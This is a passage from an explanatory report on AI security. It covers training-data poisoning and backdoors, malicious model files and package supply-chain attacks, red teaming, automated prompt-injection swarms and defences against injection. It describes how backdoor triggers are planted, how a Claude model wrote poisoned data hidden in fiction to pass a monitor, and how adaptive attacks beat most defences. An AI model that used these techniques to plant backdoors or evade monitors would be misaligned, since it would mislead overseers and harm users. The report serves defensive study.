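Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, a trigger made a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. This backdoor worked about as often with 100,000 clean examples in the training data as with 1,000. Triggers that resembled the real one rarely set off either backdoor.

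Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate a complete attack on a product. Their largest model is small by current standards, so 250 documents may not be enough to poison the largest current models. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and a backdoor that made an agent steal files only in certain situations might need more examples.

A pre-training backdoor would also have to survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant, which these experiments didn't test. Earlier studies disagree about how likely backdoors are to survive it. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

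Placing the documents on the web is probably the easiest step. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. The developer's filters are a greater obstacle, at least for this attack, because each poisoned document was mostly gibberish that a basic quality check would probably remove.

### Poison that passes inspection

Other harmful training data looks much more innocent. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would behave in harmful ways its developers didn't intend. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor and eventually succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction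 and role-play. The experiment shows that data can pass a realistic check and still do harm, although an outside attacker could rarely practise against a company's private monitor, and Anthropic has other defences besides screening.

Filtering can fail even when nobody is trying to defeat it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) looked for the causes of unwanted habits, such as confusion about the date, in a version of Google's Gemini. For some small sets of prompts, removing the prompts from the fine-tuning data didn't fix the habit, but having a different model write the answers did. The habit seems to have come largely from the model that wrote the original answers, through examples that didn't obviously show it.

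Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to a training set can strengthen the effect of poisoned data that remains in it. They instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

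Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists work by contrast. In the poisoned data, every example is a number task and every example mentions Michael, so training can't separate the two. It links the German habit mainly to the number task, which doesn't appear in the test questions. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves Michael's name as the better explanation. The researchers express this with a simple formula for L, the share of the habit that the trained model shows when the trigger is present:

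L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + n))

In this formula, p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean examples of the same kind. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 clean examples are added. The formula reproduces the general pattern, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% isn't evidence for it.

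The effect was smaller in a test of harmful behaviour. When the researchers replaced four-fifths of the poisoned examples with clean ones, the share of misaligned replies when the trigger was present rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. The language experiments all used small models and purpose-made data, and the clean data usually had to resemble the poisoned data closely to produce the effect. In the German experiment, ordinary instruction data did not produce it.

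Still, a company that checks each supplier's data separately could approve two batches that are harmless alone but create a backdoor together. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing anything that identifies the source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing the data, but they haven't tested this.

### Model files that run code

Many companies download a finished model instead of training one. Some model files use pickle, a Python format that saves an object as instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call functions, so an attacker can add one that runs a command on the computer of anyone who loads the file. The command runs during loading, before the model receives any prompts. This is an example of unsafe deserialization, which Shifat and colleagues also found in vLLM, a program for running language models.

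Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, prevents this by leaving out the instructions. A safetensors file starts with a list of the model's arrays of numbers, giving each one's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The numbers follow the list. The loading program only has to copy them into memory, so nothing in the file needs to run.

The protection covers only that file. Some models come with separate Python code that the user has to run, and an attacker could put a harmful command there instead.

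Safetensors also can't detect a backdoor in the weights. A model that writes gibberish after a trigger has the same arrays and the same kinds of numbers as a clean model. The loading program can check that an array has the right number of columns, but it can't check what the model will write.

Comparing a downloaded model with the original doesn't always reveal tampering either. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has altered their weights to remove refusals. Harabor, Ye and colleagues point out in *Ghost Hunt* that these weights differ from the originals anyway, so a user couldn't easily tell whether someone had also added a backdoor.

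They also tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion weights by adjusting the models' internal signals as they ran. Adjustments based on a set of general questions worked no better than random adjustments. An adjustment based on the trigger worked better, but a user who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger.

### The LiteLLM compromise

An attacker can also affect an AI product by tampering with its software dependencies, without changing its model. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. Developers who installed them had asked for a real package from a known project, unlike the victims of attacks that use invented package names.

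PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used in their release process. The compromise exposed a token for publishing packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, looked for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent what they found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also added a type of file that Python can run whenever it starts, even in a program that doesn't use LiteLLM.

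People and automated systems downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM said they were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The download count fits PyPI's figure better. At LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 downloads a minute, there would be only 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes, and many of those would be of older versions. As with Cline's malicious release, the number of affected machines may be much lower than the number of downloads.

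PyPI quarantined the versions after users reported them, and they were gone by the end of the afternoon. LiteLLM's developers replaced their credentials and brought in Mandiant, Google's security investigation team. They also checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of tampering, and a second company, Veria Labs, reviewed that finding. On 30 March, the developers announced a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt release system. Besides installing it, affected users had to replace every password and key on the affected machines, because the thief could still use stolen ones after the malware was removed.

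Many users received the malware because their software automatically installed the newest version. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations did this. It recommends a lock file, which records the exact version of each package and a hash (a short code computed from the package's contents). If the contents change, the hash no longer matches and the installation stops.

PyPI also recommends waiting a few days before installing a new version. A three-day wait would have avoided this attack, but it would delay urgent security fixes, so developers need a way to exempt those from the wait.

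Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that they used stolen GitHub tokens to push and approve malicious packages, which appeared on PyPI and on Docker, a system for distributing programs together with everything they need to run. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) described how the new malware ran when Python started and stole credentials. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a similar attack in November, when attackers released two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework package in about half an hour.

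### What signatures, records of origin and inventories prove

Three kinds of evidence can help a company judge the files it receives. A digital signature lets anyone with the publisher's public key check that a file was signed with the matching secret key. A record of origin links the file to the source code and release process that produced it. A component inventory lists the packages, models and datasets in a product.

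| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The file hasn't changed since someone signed it with a particular key | That the signer was honest, or that nobody had stolen the key |
| Record of origin | Which source code and release process produced the file | That the source code or training data was safe |
| Inventory | Which products contain a given component, if the list is complete | That the component is free of malware or backdoors |

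In March, the LiteLLM attacker bypassed the project's normal release process and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. Users who required a record of origin could have rejected such a release if the project's genuine releases normally had one. LiteLLM has since adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which can supply these records and replaces long-lasting tokens with short-lived ones.

That would help less against attackers who can approve a release themselves, as the October attackers did with stolen tokens. A malicious release that goes through the usual process can have an accurate record of origin and a valid signature.

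The same limits apply to models. A company that downloads a signed model can detect whether someone has swapped the file for an altered copy. But if the developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned documents, the signature will match a file that contains a backdoor. A record of origin might name the web collections used in training without showing that 250 of their documents were poisoned. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) argues more generally that a safeguard at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another.

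Inventories are most useful after someone has discovered a problem. In March, companies had to find every product that contained the two malicious versions of LiteLLM. Some developers had LiteLLM without choosing to install it, because an agent framework or MCP server could install it automatically. A complete inventory would have shown where it was, but would have given no warning before the first report. Chu has published a format for inventories of agents. These inventories can go out of date quickly if the agent installs new packages as it works.

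## How vulnerabilities are found and reported

The developer of the email assistant can start looking for weaknesses before building it, using threat modelling. This means working out what an attacker might want from a product and how they could get it. The team first lists the assets, which include the mailbox, the power to send mail in the user's name, the passwords its tools use and the computing budget. It then lists every input that an outsider could influence.

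| Untrusted input | Who could control it | What they might want | A question to settle before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text typed into the assistant | Anyone with an account | Other customers' mail | Does every search check whose mailbox it is reading? |
| Incoming emails and attachments | Anyone who knows the user's address | The user's files, or a message sent in her name | Can a reply leave before she has read it? |
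| Tool descriptions and results | The tool's supplier, or someone who broke into its systems | Control over the other tools | Does the software notice when a description changes? |
| Saved notes about the user | Anyone whose text shaped an earlier session | Influence over later sessions | Can the user see and delete the notes? |
| Model files and code packages | Suppliers and their attackers | The server and its keys | Does the installer check each file's hash? |

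An omission at this stage carries over into the tests. A team that forgets to list saved notes will probably never test them.

Microsoft's AI red team describes each possible attack by its system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact. In the print shop example, the actor is a scammer and the technique is hidden text in an email. The weakness is that the assistant mixes outside text with instructions, and the impact is a leaked bank statement. The actor can also be an ordinary user who triggers a failure by accident.

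### Tracing model output through code

If the team has the source code, it can look for places where untrusted text reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database command or the send function. Taint analysis automates this search by marking outside data as tainted and following it through the code.

Taint analysis can't trace data through a call to a language model. Suppose the assistant's prompt contains the user's time zone and the print shop's email. The analysis can track both into the model, but no code describes how the model uses them to produce its answer. It can treat the whole answer as tainted, which causes false alarms, or ignore the connection and miss real attacks. Asking another model to judge isn't reliable either. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), GPT-5.5 used the code, prompt and output to predict whether an attacker's text could reach a dangerous operation.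 It scored 50% on a measure that combines precision and recall.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies which inputs a model used from its attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in most language models. The researchers proved that a small change to an input can affect the output only through attention to that input. But a model can attend to text without using it, and text that receives little attention can still determine the answer. They therefore trained their tool on labelled examples to recognise the inputs that the model had used.

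When set to miss about 1% of the real connections, the tool correctly cleared 44% to 66% of the inputs that hadn't influenced the answer. The 1% is an average for calls like those in the labelled examples. An attacker can look for unusual calls, where the miss rate may be higher, so the tool is better at reducing false alarms than at proving that a product is safe.

Finding a path from outside input to a dangerous operation doesn't prove that an attacker can use it. The model may never choose the tool the attack needs, or a filter may stop the attack. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines code analysis with live tests. The system maps an agent's components and safeguards, and marks possible weaknesses using public vulnerability reports and a scan by Claude Code. It then looks for these paths, writes an attack for each one and tries it in a realistic conversation with the agent's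 safeguards on.

In tests on five popular open-source agents, including Aider and Cline, AgentLens found about 70 paths and successfully attacked 44 of them, taking an average of 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the reported issues have CVE numbers so far. In a separate test on Langflow, a tool for building agents, AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, while an earlier tool that only reads code confirmed none. AgentLens needs the source code, so outsiders can't use it on most hosted products.

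### Red teaming by people

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, January 2025) describes Microsoft's experience, drawing on more than 80 operations since 2021. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots.

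The first of the paper's eight lessons is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. The same model needs different tests in a writing aid and in a medical product. Another lesson is that attackers rarely need advanced mathematics. Some research attacks calculate how each token affects the output, which requires access to the model's weights, but simply rewording the prompt often works just as well. Attackers can also look for ordinary bugs in the software around the model. In one video-processing product, the team found that an outdated component let an attacker make the server send requests to internal systems.

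Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark measures known problems with a fixed set of tests, while a red team looks for problems that no existing test covers. Microsoft built an open-source tool, PyRIT, to generate and score attacks in bulk, but Bullwinkel and colleagues still consider people essential. Someone has to decide which risks matter, and judging an answer may take medical knowledge or familiarity with another culture. Harms such as bias are common but hard to measure. The paper also recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, because no product is completely secure.

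The paper records one company's experience and doesn't estimate how many weaknesses its red team missed. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) warns that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A company's statement that it red-teamed a product means little unless the company also describes who tested what, for how long and with what access.

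Later teams have recruited far more people. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition in 2025 with over 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena drew a similar number of participants. Competitions bring in a variety of ideas that a small team may lack, but participants focus on whatever earns prizes, and public contests are poorly suited to testing unreleased products.

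### Automated attackers

Models now do much of the work that Microsoft assigned to people in its lessons. For *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Google DeepMind researchers built a group of 16 AI agents that search for prompt injections together. The agents work in eight teams of two, and most teams start with a strategy that has worked before. Each agent can test 20 attacks, see the best attempts so far and leave notes for the others.

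The researchers tested the swarm on 100 invented tasks. In one, a user asks an assistant to book a tutoring session, and the attacker controls the booking tool's reply. The swarm has to make the assistant record particular blood pressure and heart rate readings with an unrelated health tool. Most of the goals are deliberately harmless, since a model that would follow other instructions hidden in a tool's reply might still refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft.

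| Target model | Attacked successfully within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% of tasks | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker in all these tests. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it did not succeed on any of the 100 tasks within 150 attempts. A developer who had tested only with the weaker attacker might have concluded that the model was immune. The tests left out the extra safeguards around Google's models in products, so attacks should succeed less often against a finished product.

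Other developers train a model specifically to attack. OpenAI's GPT-Red, for example, trains an attacker and a defender against each other, so that each must improve as the other does.

### How to read an attack success rate

Published attack success rates are often based on different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an earlier comparison of two jailbreak methods on Meta's model Llama 2, in which one had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. The first method generated 392 answers to each request and selected the most promising one, while the second generated only one. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers would be 98%.

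The researchers also repeated harmful requests to a smaller version of Llama 2 without using a jailbreak. With settings that made the model's answers more random, at least one of 50 attempts succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of the same model, the best jailbreak reached 88% with about 50 attempts. The two studies judged success differently, but the results suggest that much of the jailbreak's apparent success came from repeated attempts.

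The attacker's knowledge of the model also matters. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the weights, those who can see the probabilities behind each answer, and those who see only the text. Even small differences in access can change an attack's result. Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate rose from 0% to 8% when the Google DeepMind researchers let it read the reasoning of its target, Gemini 4 Argon.

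An attacker who knows about a defence can design an attack around it. One defence repeats the user's request after any outside text, to keep the model on its task. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% for a standard set of attacks against it. When they used an automated search to adjust the attacks, the rate rose above 95%. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a step the model had to complete before it could do what the user asked, so repeating the user's request didn't stop the attack.

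Someone also has to decide which attacks succeeded, and this is often another language model. If the true success rate is α, the judge recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two models. The judge is right 80% of the time for both models, but makes different mistakes. For the first model, it counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed attacks as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. For the second, it counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed attacks as successes, so the measured rate is 46% and the model looks safer than it is.

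False positives matter most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 0.5% of attacks on a model succeed, and the judge correctly marks 90% of the successes as successes but also marks 2% of the failures as successes. The measured success rate is then about 2.4%, and roughly four in five of the recorded successes are mistakes. A tester can avoid much of this problem by reading the apparent successes, as Nasr and colleagues did, or by using a fixed rule where the goal is an exact tool call.

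The test set may also be poor. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful requests about politics from a published jailbreak test. They found that answering two clearly wouldn't break OpenAI's rules and that seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests isn't evidence that a model is dangerous.

Good tests also go out of date, because developers can train their models on published attacks. Recent Gemini models fail on fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the Arena, but the Google DeepMind swarm still found new attacks. The goals were different, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. The old attacks are still useful for checking that a known weakness hasn't returned.

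### Why coordinated disclosure fits models badly

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a vulnerability privately, gives the vendor time to fix it, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. This works best when one vendor owns the faulty code and can issue a patch.

The same attack can work on models from several companies, so a researcher may have to report it to each of them. For example, if an email makes an assistant forward private messages and the same wording works on models from four companies, the researcher has to tell the assistant's developer and all four model providers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share such reports with competitors. If the researcher publishes after only one company has fixed the problem, she may expose customers of another company that was never told about it.

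The vendor may also be unable to reproduce the attack. If it works 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten independent tries will all fail. If the report doesn't give the success rate, an engineer could reasonably close it as a mistake.

Cattell and colleagues point out that users of hosted models often can't see which version they are using, and that nobody outside the company can reproduce a flaw after the provider changes the model. Customers can't keep the old version for comparison, so outsiders have only the provider's word that the change addressed the cause of the flaw and not just the reported prompt.

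### FLARE-AI's survey of reporting systems

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting problems in AI, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Some AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even more didn't know about the public bodies that coordinate reports of software flaws.

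Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, and nine allow public disclosure. OpenAI's form on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the form for MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. The experts disagreed about the right length. People who file reports want short forms, while those who receive them want enough detail to act on. Most forms ask for the name of the model but have no separate fields for its version or how the reporter accessed it, even though a flaw may affect a model in a coding tool but not on the provider's own website.

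Some evidence is illegal to possess, so a researcher who finds that an image generator produces sexual images of children could commit a crime by saving or submitting one as proof. Only one of the 12 systems had guidance on such cases in its form.

FLARE-AI, the researchers' own system, has six required fields and shows up to 30 depending on the user's answers. Users can download the finished report or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once. The system directs people with evidence of child abuse to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the material. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, but Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

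*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that only 16% of AI vendors specified which AI problems they accepted reports about. Another 44% had policies that didn't mention AI, and 39% rejected reports about AI problems or had no way to receive them.

### Bug bounties and legal protection

A vulnerability disclosure programme sets out how researchers can report a flaw, but may not pay them. A bug bounty pays for valid reports, and usually pays more when the flaw is more serious. Google's AI programme, for example, pays up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses. Normally the first person to report a flaw gets the money, and a researcher whose finding falls outside the programme's scope gets nothing. Bounties therefore direct researchers' attention to what the vendor has chosen to include, and many programmes exclude jailbreaks.

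Testing someone else's product can also be legally risky. CyberScoop recounts that in 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer seek charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. It's less clear whether this policy covers someone who tests a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice. A provider can also suspend a researcher's account for breaking its terms of use. A 2024 paper described by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI found that none of seven leading developers fully protected outside testers.

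A safe harbor is a company's promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, has offered a standard version for security research since 2022. In January 2026 it added one for AI research, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). The AI version protects researchers only from companies that adopt it. If the researcher testing the email assistant reads a real customer's mail, the developer's promise won't stop that customer from suing her.

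### AI systems as finders of flaws

AI systems now find many vulnerabilities in ordinary software without human help. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence in November. In one case, independent firms checked 1,752 findings from Claude Mythos Preview and confirmed 90.6%. Some were in code that experts had examined for years.

The number of published CVE records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Records that list an AI system as a finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. That is under 3% of the total for those ten months, but most records don't list the tool used to find the vulnerability, so nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI.

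Vendors haven't become faster at fixing vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It reached 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure comes from only 28 fixed cases.

A steady median can hide a growing backlog, because it includes only the flaws that vendors have fixed. The share of reports that lead to a fix varies widely:

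| Programme | How it reports flaws | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep | Selected reports to software maintainers | 87 | 94% |
| Patch the Planet | Large numbers of reports to maintainers | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | Large numbers of reports to maintainers | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Large numbers of reports to maintainers | 3,216 | 5% |

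The programmes cover different software, and maintainers have had less time to deal with recent reports. The problem also predates language models, since maintainers fixed only 26% of the reports from syzbot, an older automated tester, within 90 days. Still, a maintainer who works on a project in the evenings can't handle hundreds of new machine-generated reports. Lbath and colleagues recommend that people who use AI to find flaws confirm each one and include a proposed fix. They also think AI discovery helps most when a company scans its own code, because the people who receive the findings can make the repairs.

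The time from disclosure to attack hasn't clearly changed either. Among vulnerabilities that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was two to five days in every year since 2022. In laboratory tests, models have built working browser attacks from public patches within hours, which suggests the delay could fall.

Faster discovery also makes it harder to keep a flaw secret while the vendor fixes it. One older estimate put the chance that someone else would find a privately held zero-day at about 5.7% a year, so a 90-day wait seemed fairly safe. But in October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. The maintainers of Linux now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public.

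## Making the model and its filters harder to fool

A developer can make it harder for hidden text to fool the email assistant by marking outside text so that the model can recognise it, training the model to give that text less authority, or adding a separate program that screens what goes in and comes out. All three methods can lower the share of attacks that succeed, but none offers the guarantee of a parameterised database query.

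### Marking outside text

Microsoft researchers introduced spotlighting in March 2024. The product's software alters outside text before it enters the prompt, and the system prompt tells the model to recognise the alteration and never take instructions from text that has it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions. If the print shop's email reads "The meeting is at ten.", they would change it as follows:

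- Delimiting puts symbols around the text: `<<The meeting is at ten.>>`
- Datamarking puts a symbol between the words: `The^meeting^is^at^ten.`
- Encoding rewrites the text in another form, such as base64: `VGhlIG1lZXRpbmcgaXMgYXQgdGVuLg==`

Hines and colleagues tested these defences on 1,000 documents, each containing a variation of one simple attack that told the model to drop its task and write a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without protection, more than half of the attacks worked. A warning in the system prompt made little difference, and delimiters cut the success rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0%. Datamarking didn't lower the model's scores on ordinary language tests. Encoding did, because GPT-3.5 Turbo often misread the encoded text, though GPT-4 read it well.

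An attacker who knows the delimiters can include the closing symbol in an email, so that the rest of the email appears to come from outside the marked text. Hines and colleagues therefore advise against delimiting. For datamarking, they suggest using a new random marker for every request. If the marker is five characters drawn from a set of 20, an attacker has to guess among 20^5, or 3.2 million, possibilities.

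It isn't clear why spotlighting works. Its inventors thought it made the source of the text more obvious to the model, but acknowledged that they had no clear explanation. Google tested a version that inserts a marker every eight characters. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this version worked mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens, and would probably work less well in some languages.

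Hines and colleagues compare the problem to old telephone networks, which carried voices and control tones on the same line. Callers who could imitate the tones made free calls. Telephone companies solved this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, which current language models don't have.

### Training the model to rank its sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (April 2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to rank the system prompt above the user's messages, and both above text from tools. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, the email assistant should answer in Spanish if its user asks, but ignore the request for a bank statement in the print shop's email.

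To train the model on compatible instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels and taught the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without the hostile text. They treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting, which is safe but prevents some legitimate uses.

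In tests, training GPT-3.5 Turbo with the hierarchy improved its resistance to system prompt extraction by 63% and to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training data included no jailbreaks. The model also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still work. In July, Willison (2024) reported Johann Rehberger's finding that common prompt injections still worked on GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained with the hierarchy.

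OpenAI has since added a level for developers, between its own system messages and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the answers that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the highest. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Each level can narrow the choice of answers but can't bring back an answer that a higher level has ruled out. If the developer forbids sending attachments and the print shop's email asks for one, the model ignores the email. But if the email tells the assistant to recommend a particular bank, and no higher level has mentioned banks, the rule, read literally, would let the print shop choose the bank. The model therefore also has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request, which is harder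 than spotting a contradiction.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, while another model kept revising its attacks. A short program checked each answer. Some tasks penalised needless refusals, so the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything. Across 16 tests, the trained model respected the hierarchy in 94.1% of cases on average, up from 84.1% before training. Against people who adapted their attacks, the rate rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model did as well as before on science and mathematics tests, but its answers won 66% of comparisons with those of an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

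The hierarchy also depends on the surrounding software to label text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a trained model gives more weight to any text with a privileged label, even if the label is wrong. If the email program mislabels the print shop's message as the user's, the training makes the attack more likely to work. Some attackers forge the labels inside their own text.

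Developers now train models against automated attackers, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5.6 against its attack model, GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from August 2026, in which about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the last two being other versions of GPT-5.6. These rates are shares of attempts in OpenAI's own tests and don't measure a customer's odds of a breach. The direct attacks came from the model OpenAI had used in training, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often.

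VentureBeat found that each company uses its own tests, which makes their results hard to compare. Even within one company, results can vary greatly with the attacker, as they did when Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with collected attacks and with the automated attacker Shade.

### Screening input and output

A classifier is a separate model, often much smaller than the main one, that sorts text into groups such as "attack" and "harmless". It gives each text a score, and the software blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. An input classifier can check the print shop's email before it enters the prompt, and an output classifier can check the assistant's answer or tool call before the software acts on it.

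Developers can greatly reduce successful attacks by adding a classifier, which doesn't require retraining the main model. Anthropic's injection detectors, for example, cut Shade's success rate in the Fable 5.1 test by more than three-quarters. But classifiers also flag some harmless text by mistake, and these false alarms matter more when attacks are rare.

Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an attack. A classifier catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. Among a million emails, it would produce these results:

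| | Emails | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

There are about 100 false alarms for each real attack. The share of flagged emails that contain an attack is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

A person reviewing the alarms would soon stop taking them seriously. If the software deleted every flagged email instead, the user would lose one in every hundred harmless messages, perhaps including important ones.

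To get only one false alarm per attack, the developer would have to lower the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%. Raising the threshold would lower the rate, but the classifier would miss more attacks. The developer could also send flagged emails to a second, slower classifier. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 98 attacks and 100 false alarms would remain flagged after both checks. In practice, both classifiers would probably misclassify the same odd but harmless emails.

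The 99% is also an average over the attacks in a test. An attacker who can try different wordings will look for one that the classifier misses.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. It later appeared at the USENIX Security 2026 conference. Three of the defences change the prompt, three train the model, four use classifiers, and two rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. One of the last two, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call again, MELON treats the call as caused by text from outside sources.

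Most of the 12 defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack method for each defence and adjusted the attacks based on the results. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table gives results for some of the defences with Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of an adaptive search |
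|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| PromptGuard, a classifier | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor, a classifier | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI, a classifier | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard, a classifier | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |

The last column shows the share of test cases in which the search found at least one working attack within 800 tries, not the share of tries that worked. The spotlighting result is little evidence of how well datamarking or encoding works, because Nasr and colleagues describe a version that uses delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had already advised against.

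PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. The attack success rate also stayed well below 90% for several defenses paired with GPT-5 Mini, including spotlighting at 47%. Nasr and colleagues think a larger search for attacks would have beaten those too.

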